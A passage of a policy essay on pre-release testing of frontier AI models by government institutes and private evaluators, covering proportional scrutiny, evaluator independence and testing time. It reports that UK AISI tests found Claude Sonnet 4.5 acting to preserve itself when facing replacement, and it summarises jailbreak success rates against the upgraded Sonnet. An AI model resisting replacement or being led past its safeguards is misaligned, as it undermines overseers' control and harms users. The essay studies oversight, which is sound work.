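In 2024 US AISI relied heavily on public benchmarks for biology, hacking, machine learning and harmful requests. This made its work easy to check, but developers could also see the questions. UK AISI built more of its own tests. It had 32 private hacking tasks, and it developed a private set of 115 requests for help with crimes in consultation with the UK Home Office.

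UK AISI also tested the limits of the upgraded Sonnet by hand, though on only three tasks. In the hardest, the model had to find and exploit three weaknesses in a computer system. It consistently found two but could not complete the central step, even with hints. The automatic score recorded only a failure, while the hints showed how far the model could get.

The attempts to break Sonnet involved less searching. UK AISI used known types of attack and tuned none of them to the new model. One attack, developed for the previous Sonnet, got the new one to comply with 78% of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. Another raised the share of harmful agent tasks the model went along with from 13% to 84%. These results were alarming even without new attacks, but they left open what a team with more time might have found. US AISI said that future tests would benefit from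 more work on developing jailbreaks.

Later safeguard testing went further. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said government researchers found previously unknown weaknesses and attack techniques in their systems. This is the clearest sign that the institutes have looked beyond known faults, and the companies had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products. The helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes and internal guidance that UK AISI received in 2025 probably made the work easier.

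UK AISI has also begun to explore how models behave when nobody has asked them to do anything harmful. It put Sonnet 4.5 in situations where the model discovered that it was about to be replaced, and recorded whether the model acted to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 did so about half as often as Sonnet 4. UK AISI warned that such figures are useful for comparing models but don't show how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

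UK AISI has a stronger published record on this condition than the American center. The American center has also tested safeguards and worked with UK AISI on how to read the records of agent tests, but it has since stopped publishing its research. Its mission also limits it to "demonstrable risks", a phrase that fits dangers someone has already shown to exist. Staff therefore have little encouragement to spend time looking for a fault that may not exist.

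## Proportionality: matching scrutiny to risk

Even a determined evaluator can't examine every release in depth. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want the amount of scrutiny to rise with the risk a model poses. They suggest six proxies for that risk:

- Capability: a more capable model is more likely to have dangerous abilities. Even a harmless one will attract more users and do more important work, so its mistakes will matter more.
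- Novelty of design: people understand a model less well if its developer used a new training method, or far more data and computing power than before.
- Proneness to accidents.
- Potential for misuse.
- Field of use: mistakes cost more in aviation, medicine or law enforcement.
- Number of people affected.

These proxies can rank models differently. A simple chatbot may have 500 million users, while a model that is very good at hacking may go to only 50 companies. The paper doesn't say how to weigh one proxy against another. The hacking model should probably get priority for testing before release, because a cyberattack can do its damage before anyone reacts, whereas users will notice and report many of the chatbot's faults.

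Anderljung and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where an altered version of an existing aircraft faces less scrutiny than an entirely new design. This approach is sensible, but it can go wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX, which they mention elsewhere as a case of rushed certification, was an altered version of a 1960s aircraft. Its new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Regulators can spend less time on parts that haven't changed, but they still need to check how a change affects the whole aircraft.

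For AI, the paper suggests a set of tiers modelled on biosafety levels, which grade laboratories from 1 to 4. A laboratory that handles harmless microbes needs little more than good hygiene, while one that handles Ebola needs airlocks and sealed suits. Biologists usually know which organism they are working with before they choose the precautions, but the developer of a new AI model doesn't yet know exactly what the model can do.

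### Estimating risk before testing

The right amount of testing depends on what a model can do, and the main way to find that out is to test it. A regulator who underestimates a model will order a light test, which may miss the ability that would have shown the estimate was too low.

Anderljung and colleagues propose that regulators predict a model's capabilities from earlier models, then raise or lower the scrutiny as its actual capabilities become clear. Evaluators could also study smaller models of the same kind, inspect the training data and test the model at intervals during training. This approach matches scrutiny to risk only if the first round of tests is cheap enough to run on every model and good enough to detect unexpected capabilities.

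In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted part of the model's coding performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

Suppose a company's last four models solved 10, 15, 20 and 25 of an institute's 100 hacking tasks. The institute expects the next model to solve about 30 and plans a ten-day test. By the eighth day, the model has solved 60. The paper's answer works here if the institute can extend the test and the developer will wait, but it wouldn't work if the jump were in biology and the institute had tested only hacking. Prediction is weakest for an ability that earlier models lacked completely, because there is no trend to extend.

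The government took about two months to adjust to the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, whereas the company adjusted at once. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had exceptional hacking abilities. It limited early access to a small group of critical infrastructure firms, which reportedly used the model to find thousands of software weaknesses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The announcement prompted the June executive order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

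On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. It was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards, and officials had relied on no formal test or agreed threshold. The ASPIRE paper recommends raising scrutiny in response to new evidence, but the officials acted after the model had been released and customers were already using it.

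Scrutiny of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 increased and then eased. By 8 July, 12 days after the limited first release, the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials published no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned something reassuring in that time.

Conversely, a minor update can make a product more dangerous even if the model, and therefore its predicted capabilities, stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A developer might connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. In the earlier invented example, the model gave ten times as many correct dangerous answers because it refused less often, although its capabilities had not changed.

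No regulator could order a full test after every such change. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw the findings when those conditions change. Automatic monitoring would track the settings that change quickly, while major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review. A company's management and safety culture change more slowly, so auditors could examine them once or twice a year. For small updates, this approach works better than prediction, but it requires the auditor to stay involved after the release.

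### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These grade how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, whereas biosafety levels grade how dangerous the work is. An audit could reach AAL-3 and find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are judgments made in January 2026.

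| Level | What the auditor assumes | Length and cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements are largely true | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | The areas it samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving it | Months; about $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investment |
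| AAL-4 | The company may use every opportunity to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investment |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on one system, read some internal documents and interview a few key staff. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would probably miss anything the company had deliberately hidden.

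AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting but could still miss a well-planned fraud. At AAL-3, auditors may examine anything in the company, and they track its computing power to find undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 adds inspections at short notice and checks for hardware tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

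They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might, for example, be one that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They deliberately leave open who should meet the two higher levels, but say these may suit cases where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. This usefully adds to the six proxies, which cover the model and its use but not the developer's incentives.

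Dishonesty also makes risk harder to estimate. If a company's level of scrutiny depends on how capable its models are, it can understate their abilities and qualify for a lighter audit, which is less likely to expose the understatement. Basing the level on models that outsiders have already tested makes understatement more difficult, but it still wouldn't reveal a sudden jump in capability in a model the company had kept secret.

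The joint government tests of 2024 fall near the bottom of this scale. The institutes had access only briefly and tested the models mostly by querying them. They did not examine how the companies made decisions or check that the public received the version they had tested. This level of testing may have been enough for those models, but it would be hard to defend for a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

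### Which releases the institutes tested

For 21 months, until May 2026, US agreements on pre-release testing covered only Anthropic and OpenAI, the first companies to accept it. A selection based on risk would almost certainly have included Google, one of the leading developers.

Some of the models the institutes tested looked like modest changes. An evaluator going by name alone might have skipped the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was officially an upgrade of a model with the same name. It scored 12 percentage points above the best comparison model in UK AISI's general reasoning test.

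Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how labelling a model "experimental" can reduce scrutiny of it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test. Google released 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and later told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after release. A timeline by the campaign group PauseAI records that anyone could use the model for free, and that Google published no safety report at the time because it considered the release "experimental". The label did not reduce the model's capability or the number of people who could use it, and under the paper's proxies both were reasons for more testing before release.

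The institutes have tested Chinese models after release. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all of which have public weights. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 slightly earlier in the process. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written before the weights were out, found the model well below the best recent models at hacking. If the institutes had found something alarming, they could have warned defenders before anyone could download the model, but they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

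Lower capability is a reasonable argument for testing such models less. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a range of benchmarks. However, an eight-month lag doesn't make a model safe if the frontier is moving quickly. If the same lag applied to hacking, a model with public weights would match the Mythos of April 2026 by about December. The Kimi K3 result suggests the lag in hacking may be longer, though the test was preliminary.

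Developers also cannot recall a model once its weights are public, and users can get around its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to trick it, but that resistance offers little protection once a user controls the model. Evaluators should therefore test an open-weight model more thoroughly before release than a closed model of the same ability.

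The number of users does not seem to have mattered much in the American choice of which models to test. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage. Testing it was still worthwhile because it was more capable than earlier open-weight models. CAISI also has a specific duty to compare foreign models with American ones, so its attention to Chinese models doesn't show that it considered them the most dangerous.

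The public record is not complete enough to identify every release the institutes tested beforehand. From what is known, company consent explains better than risk which closed models were tested. A company that declined testing, or that the institutes never approached, could release its models without a government test.

### The classified threshold

Under the 2026 executive order, the US government identifies risky models by a classified threshold of hacking ability, and a model that meets it is a "covered frontier model". The order lets developers ask about a model they are still working on, which provides a first, lighter check before the longer review. This broadly follows the paper's advice to adjust scrutiny once evidence arrives.

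In practice, the first check may come late. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This avoids the problem the institutes had with o1, when they tested an early version that differed from the one released. But it leaves little time to respond if a model is much more capable than expected.

Axios also learned that, under the unpublished framework, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the state of the art or the risk. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. A company just behind the leaders might therefore not know whether to expect a review.

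The case for secrecy applies mainly to the test questions and exact scores, because developers could train a model to score just under a published threshold and hostile governments could learn what American agencies can detect. The government could keep those secret and still publish the kinds of harm it considers, the process for reaching a decision and the number of models it has designated. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that secrecy lets officials widen or narrow the reviews without telling the public.

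The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody else can catch a mistake. It proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with classified work, so this would preserve most of the secrecy. The NSA may also want to examine far more models than the threshold covers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency sought access to every model but did not say which companies were taking part.

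The order's threshold measures only the danger of cyberattacks. Anderljung and colleagues also list discrimination, disinformation, election interference, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered, even if it could guide a novice through making a biological virus, or was badly biased and used to screen millions of job applicants.

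Other American testing fills part of this gap. CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical risks. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The institutes still do little testing for discrimination and surveillance, since UK AISI has stopped working on bias and CAISI concentrates on national security. Pre-release testing would reveal little about some of these harms, but it could measure whether a model treats similar job applicants differently.

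### Why the framework leaves out open models

The exclusion of open models is harder to reconcile with proportionality. According to Tech Brew, one likely reason for the exclusion is that anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which would make a safety review ineffective. This is a good reason not to rely on a test of safeguards, but it is also a reason to measure the model's abilities before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

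Tech Brew thought a second motive was more likely: the government wants American companies to build open models and compete with China's. A voluntary framework would probably make little difference to Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But his argument doesn't justify letting American companies release open models without a review.

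Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Until they do, an American open-weight model can receive less scrutiny than an American closed model with the same hacking ability, even though nobody can recall the open-weight model after release. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, as TechCentral.ie reported.

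### Too much scrutiny and too little

Tiers are supposed to spare low-risk releases from unnecessary scrutiny. A review of up to 30 days is a small burden for a company that releases one major model a year, but a company that releases a new version every month could have a model under review almost constantly. OpenAI could easily afford an AAL-1 audit, but a small developer might not be able to. Brundage and colleagues reduce this burden by limiting frontier audits to systems near the state of the art.

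The secret American threshold creates a different burden, because a company that can't tell whether it is covered may prepare for a review it doesn't need. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the arrangement. Axios reported that many of them will probably fall outside the framework, but they can't confirm this without a published rule.

Models that companies use only internally may receive too little scrutiny. The order counts its review period back from release to trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company may never trigger it. Such a model also scores low on the number of people affected, even if it has fewer safeguards than the public product and wider access to the company's computers.

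Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed limiting the burden by having companies give CAISI only models with "materially new capabilities", a few weeks before public release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, endorses the proposal. Routine updates would go ahead without delay, and the government could concentrate on the models most likely to bring new dangers. But before any outsider had seen a model, its developer would have to decide from its own tests which capabilities were new.

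## Independence: who controls the evaluator

A developer that judges for itself which of its model's capabilities are new also decides, in effect, how much outside testing the model gets. Anderljung and colleagues take from Raji and colleagues a list of four decisions over which a developer must give up some control:

- Selection and pay: who chooses the evaluator, and who pays? A developer that does both can put pressure on evaluators and reward friendly ones.
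- Scope and methods: which questions do evaluators try to answer, and how? A developer that controls the scope can put awkward questions off limits.
- Access: who decides what each evaluator can see and do?
- Use of the results: who receives the findings, and can the developer stop evaluators from passing them on?

A developer can give up one of these forms of control and keep the others. For instance, a foundation might pay the evaluator while the developer still chooses the questions.

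The paper doesn't say how much control a developer must give up. A developer can't hand over all of it, since the company has to supply the model and protect its trade secrets. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that policymakers develop standards of independence covering all four decisions, promote standard contracts, and stop companies from imposing unreasonable non-disclosure terms. An evaluator free of the developer's control can still be careless or beholden to someone else. The paper also recommends holding evaluators to account, for example through rules on conflicts of interest.

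### Why control of access amounts to a veto

Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever controls access has a de facto veto over scrutiny. Suppose a developer gives up the other three decisions completely. A regulator picks the evaluator by lot and pays it out of taxes, and the evaluator writes its own test plan and may publish whatever it likes. The evaluator wants to measure how much an unreleased model knows about making biological weapons, so it asks for a helpful-only version. If the developer refuses, it blocks that test even though it has no say over the test plan, and the evaluator has no result to publish.

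A developer rarely needs to refuse access outright to limit scrutiny. It can hand over the model three days before release, or choose a different evaluator known to be more lenient. Even without such steps, evaluators may soften their criticism because the developer decides who tests its next model.

The developer's veto is strongest for closed models before release, when outsiders have no other way to reach them. A refusal also harms the developer more if it becomes public. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that has tested several OpenAI models before release, promises to state in its public reports when its access was too limited to judge a model properly. Readers can then see that the developer partly refused access. A developer that never invites SecureBio avoids this disclosure, since there will be no report.

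### Three arrangements compared

The table applies the first three decisions to three kinds of evaluator. Contracts differ so much on what happens to the results that this question needs separate treatment.

| Decision | Government institute under a voluntary agreement | Private evaluator chosen by the developer | Evaluator required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and pay | The government staffs and funds the institute, but the developer decides whether to work with it | The developer chooses, and may pay fees or supply free computing credits | Depends on the law; the developer may still choose and pay |
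| Scope and methods | The institute designs the tests, within its government's priorities and its agreement with the developer | The two sides negotiate; a good contract leaves the methods to the evaluator | The law or a regulator sets a minimum |
| Access | The developer decides and can stop at any time | The developer decides and can stop at any time | The developer must provide what the law specifies, and a regulator or court can enforce it |

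A government institute has the clearest financial independence, because its staff keep their salaries however harsh their report is. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute attributes much of the legitimacy of outside evaluations to the absence of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. The claim is fair with respect to money, but the institute depends on developers for access, just as a private firm does. Google, for example, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

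The American institute, then called US AISI, authorised the data company Scale AI to test models on its behalf, using criteria the two would develop jointly. FedScoop reported that a company could have its model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* presented this as a way to include developers of any size and spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. Both are real benefits, but if ten companies took the test and the three with bad results kept them private, the institutes would see only seven good results and might conclude that the industry was doing well.

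A legal requirement for outside evaluation most clearly affects access, and may do little about who chooses and pays the evaluator. American law already required listed companies to have outside auditors when Enron collapsed, yet Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen. European rules on AI leave similar questions open. The European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but someone still has to decide who counts as qualified and independent. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on that subject, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

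### The pay problem

Brundage and colleagues use the term "auditee pays" for the usual commercial arrangement, in which the audited company pays the auditor. This can compromise the auditor's independence even without bribery, because the auditor wants to be hired again and a client that dislikes a report can hire another auditor.

The problem is probably worse for frontier AI than for accounting, because auditors have so few clients. Suppose an auditing firm has five frontier developers as clients and does two audits a year for each, at $500,000 an audit. If a harsh report drives one away, the firm loses $1 million a year, or 20% of its income. An accounting firm with 500 clients of equal size would lose 0.2%. These numbers are invented, though the price is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the simplest kind of audit.

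A developer can also shop around by asking several auditors how they would approach the job and hiring the most lenient. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for all audits. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing. These measures reduce the pressure on an auditor, but the client still pays for the audit, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

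The simplest alternative is to refuse the money. AVERI, the research institute that Miles Brundage directs, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI has a policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Most such groups rely on charitable donors to cover their costs instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes this support as unpredictable and too small for the amount of testing needed.

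Whether charitable money makes an evaluator independent is also in dispute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), a study of who controls the resources behind AI evaluations, treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own money because the donor can't take it back at will during the funded period. It treats credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the field, looks instead at where the grants come from. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, he writes that many evaluation groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. Both points can be true. A grant already received protects an evaluator from pressure over this year's report, but the evaluator will need another grant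 later, and some donors may own shares in the companies being tested.

Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the initial money. A developer could then no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the developers would still share an interest in mild testing, so it matters a great deal who runs the fund. Contributions would also need to be binding. If five companies each paid in $2 million a year and one could withdraw after a bad report, evaluators would know that a fifth of the money depended on keeping that company happy.

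The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes separating evaluators further from developers, through a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation objects that safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This overlooks the government institutes, but it describes much of the private market. Either proposal could stop evaluators from depending on developers for income, but neither would give them a right to access the models.

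### The AEF-1 standard

Some evaluators have tried to define independence for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, issued a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It applies to a single evaluation, so the same organisation could meet it in one project and fail it in the next. Descriptions by Adan and colleagues and by SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, give its main conditions:

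- Access and resources: evaluators can at least query the model freely, and ideally examine its internals. They have enough time and computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
- Conflicts of interest: the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses potential conflicts.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator decides on the scope and methods and on how to present the results.
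- Transparency: the evaluator describes its methods and results.
- Sensitive information: the evaluator protects dangerous details and legitimate trade secrets.

AEF-1 does not prohibit developers from paying evaluators. SecureBio, which follows the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other projects. It publicly reports which arrangement applied and never agrees to funding that depends on the results. Banning contingent pay removes the most obvious incentive to favor the developer, but evaluators may still hope to be hired again.

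In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several gaps in the standard. The standard's checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one member of its team was discussing a job with the company, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". Scientific journals' disclosure rules usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

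The ban on control covers the company under test but not its rivals. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November 2026 as one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman notes that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

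None of these cases shows that anyone softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman took the detail about the job talks from METR's own disclosures. But readers can't observe an evaluator's motives, so conflict-of-interest rules deal with circumstances instead. The Forum could close most of the gaps by asking a few more questions about past jobs, current negotiations and rivals' investments. Strict bans would exclude many qualified evaluators, since the people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them.

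Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure created by an evaluator's wish for future access. Adding a question wouldn't fix this, because disclosing a hope to test the next model doesn't remove that hope. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies, partly addresses the problem by calling for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after unflattering findings. Anderljung, Robert Trager and Rumman Chowdhury, three of the ASPIRE authors, signed it.

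### Independence from politics

All four decisions in the ASPIRE paper concern the control a developer gives up. The paper contains much less on who should take over that control and whether they will use it well. A government institute could be independent of every AI company and still test only what its ministers want tested. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors must be free from political as well as commercial influence, but the safeguards they list mainly address commercial influence.

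Some political control is proper, because voters have a say in how a public body spends their money. The British government was entitled to stop UK AISI from working on bias, whether or not that was wise. Political control does more harm when officials influence a particular finding or decide who may test a particular model. The American center is exposed to this kind of pressure. In April 2026 the government dismissed its director within days of the appointment, and a director who can be removed so easily has little protection when a finding embarrasses the government or a company it favours.

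One government's evaluators can also depend on another's. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the cybersecurity analysis, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Adan and colleagues caution that this doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. But in the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the resources behind it were never more than partly independent. In September 2026 the British institute, which had co-led the 2025 exercise, found that its own access depended on another government.

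### The White House request of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had presented the unpublished testing framework to companies in August.

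A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic appeared to have already complied with the request. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the September releases were the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

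The British government responded with restraint. According to Stan, a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The government had few other options because companies gave UK AISI their models voluntarily. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its funding gave it no right to access companies' models.

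On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the British government early access without getting into trouble with Washington. A Reuters account of the report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the change as a softer stance on international work on AI safety. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

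The security reason is serious because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to share before the software's owners have fixed them, and every additional organisation with early access could leak the model or its findings. That justifies limiting the number of testers and checking their security. It is a weaker reason to exclude an institute that had tested models alongside its American counterpart since 2024 and had found flaws that developers then fixed. British hospitals and banks also need to be secured. The companies' nationality explains why the White House could make the request, but it does not improve anyone's security.

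Going second could leave UK AISI with almost no time to test a model before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to release it on 1 October. If American agencies have exclusive access for 25 days, UK AISI has five days left. If they take the full 30, it can test the model only after release.

The public would also have lost a second opinion. The American center had stopped publishing its research by then, while UK AISI was still publishing test results. If the American center alone had tested a model before release, people outside government might have learned nothing from the testing.

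The White House reportedly made a request rather than issuing an order, but companies had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The veto that Anderljung and colleagues attributed to whoever controls access had passed, at least in part, from the developers to the US government. A developer that wanted to give British testers access to its model might no longer have felt free to do so.

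Britain could respond by passing a law that makes early access a condition of selling a frontier model there. The law would protect UK AISI from reluctant developers, but it would work less well against Washington, because a company facing contradictory demands from the two governments might leave the British market until the dispute was over. Protecting British testers from another such request would require an agreement between the two governments, which the reported reversal does not seem to have included.

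### Does cooperation beat distance?

People who defend close relationships between evaluators and developers can point to the access they provide. UK AISI got a close look at OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 by working with the company, while METR had no such help from the developer when it tested DeepSeek-R1. An evaluator that insists on complete distance from developers may have very little to report.

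METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that cooperating with a developer can give an evaluator better evidence but limit what it can publish. METR saw internal evidence about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which no outsider could have gathered from the public product. In return, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers when they rested on something it couldn't show. Readers therefore learned more than they would have from an evaluator without internal access, but they had to take much of it on trust.

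Critics reply that evaluators who depend on developers become captured, meaning they come to serve the companies they are supposed to examine. This can happen without dishonesty. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. An evaluator may choose a less provocative test or give the company the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result.

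Suppose a model has ten serious faults. An evaluator that keeps its distance from the developer finds two and reports both. One that cooperates with the developer finds eight but reports only five, leaving out three it considers uncertain. The cooperative evaluator still reports more faults, but the three it omits may well be the worst, because an evaluator is most likely to lose its next invitation by reporting a fault that could delay a release. A regulator could therefore read the longer list and still not learn about the most important faults.

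Working closely with a developer seems to help evaluators learn more, as advocates of cooperation argue, but critics make a good case that it may also lead evaluators to leave things out of their reports. Both arguments assume that developers grant access as a favour. If evaluators had a right to return, they could work closely with a developer's staff and still write an unwelcome report. Some goodwill will always be useful, because the law can compel a company to hand over a model and its documents but can't make an engineer volunteer that a test looked odd. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators as another protection, since people who examine the same company repeatedly may grow too comfortable with it. However, each new team must spend part of its limited time learning how the company works.

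Governments could remove some of the pressure without waiting for legislation. A developer could sign an agreement to share every major model with an institute for the next three years, with no right to withdraw after a bad report. The institute would still have to renegotiate eventually, but no single finding would put the next test at risk.

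## Resources and expertise: time, money, computing power and skill

An agreement that guarantees the next test is useful only if evaluators have the time, money and skill to do it properly. Anderljung and colleagues treat resources and expertise as separate conditions. Resources include time, pay that can attract leading experts, and computing power, which developers could supply as free credits. Expertise includes knowledge of many fields and deep knowledge of particular dangers. The two conditions overlap, because a skilled team may find problems that a less skilled team would miss even with more time.

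### Six months of testing

Anderljung and colleagues recommend that frontier models undergo at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming before release, and longer as the risks grow. They cite GPT-4, which they say had six months of evaluation before release, and note that new medicines and aircraft can go through several years of testing.

OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4 don't show how long an outside evaluation needs. Outsiders took part, but OpenAI was still changing the model during those months, and its own staff did some of the testing. ARC saw only early versions of the model.

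Anderljung and colleagues warn against haste by citing the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes they attribute partly to a certification process that Boeing rushed to keep up with competitive delivery schedules. But that process took more than five years, from the aircraft's launch in 2011 to its certification by the US regulator in 2017. A minimum testing period would not have removed the pressure to finish on schedule. AI developers compete in the same way, and evaluators with six months and no way to extend them will face similar pressure in the final week. The Boeing case is better evidence for letting evaluators ask for more time than for setting any fixed number of months.

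### How long evaluators have had

The testing periods that developers and evaluators have published since GPT-4 are far shorter. US AISI and UK AISI said only that they had "a limited period" of access for their joint tests in 2024. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects dates for several later models. The first four rows below use those dates.

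| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
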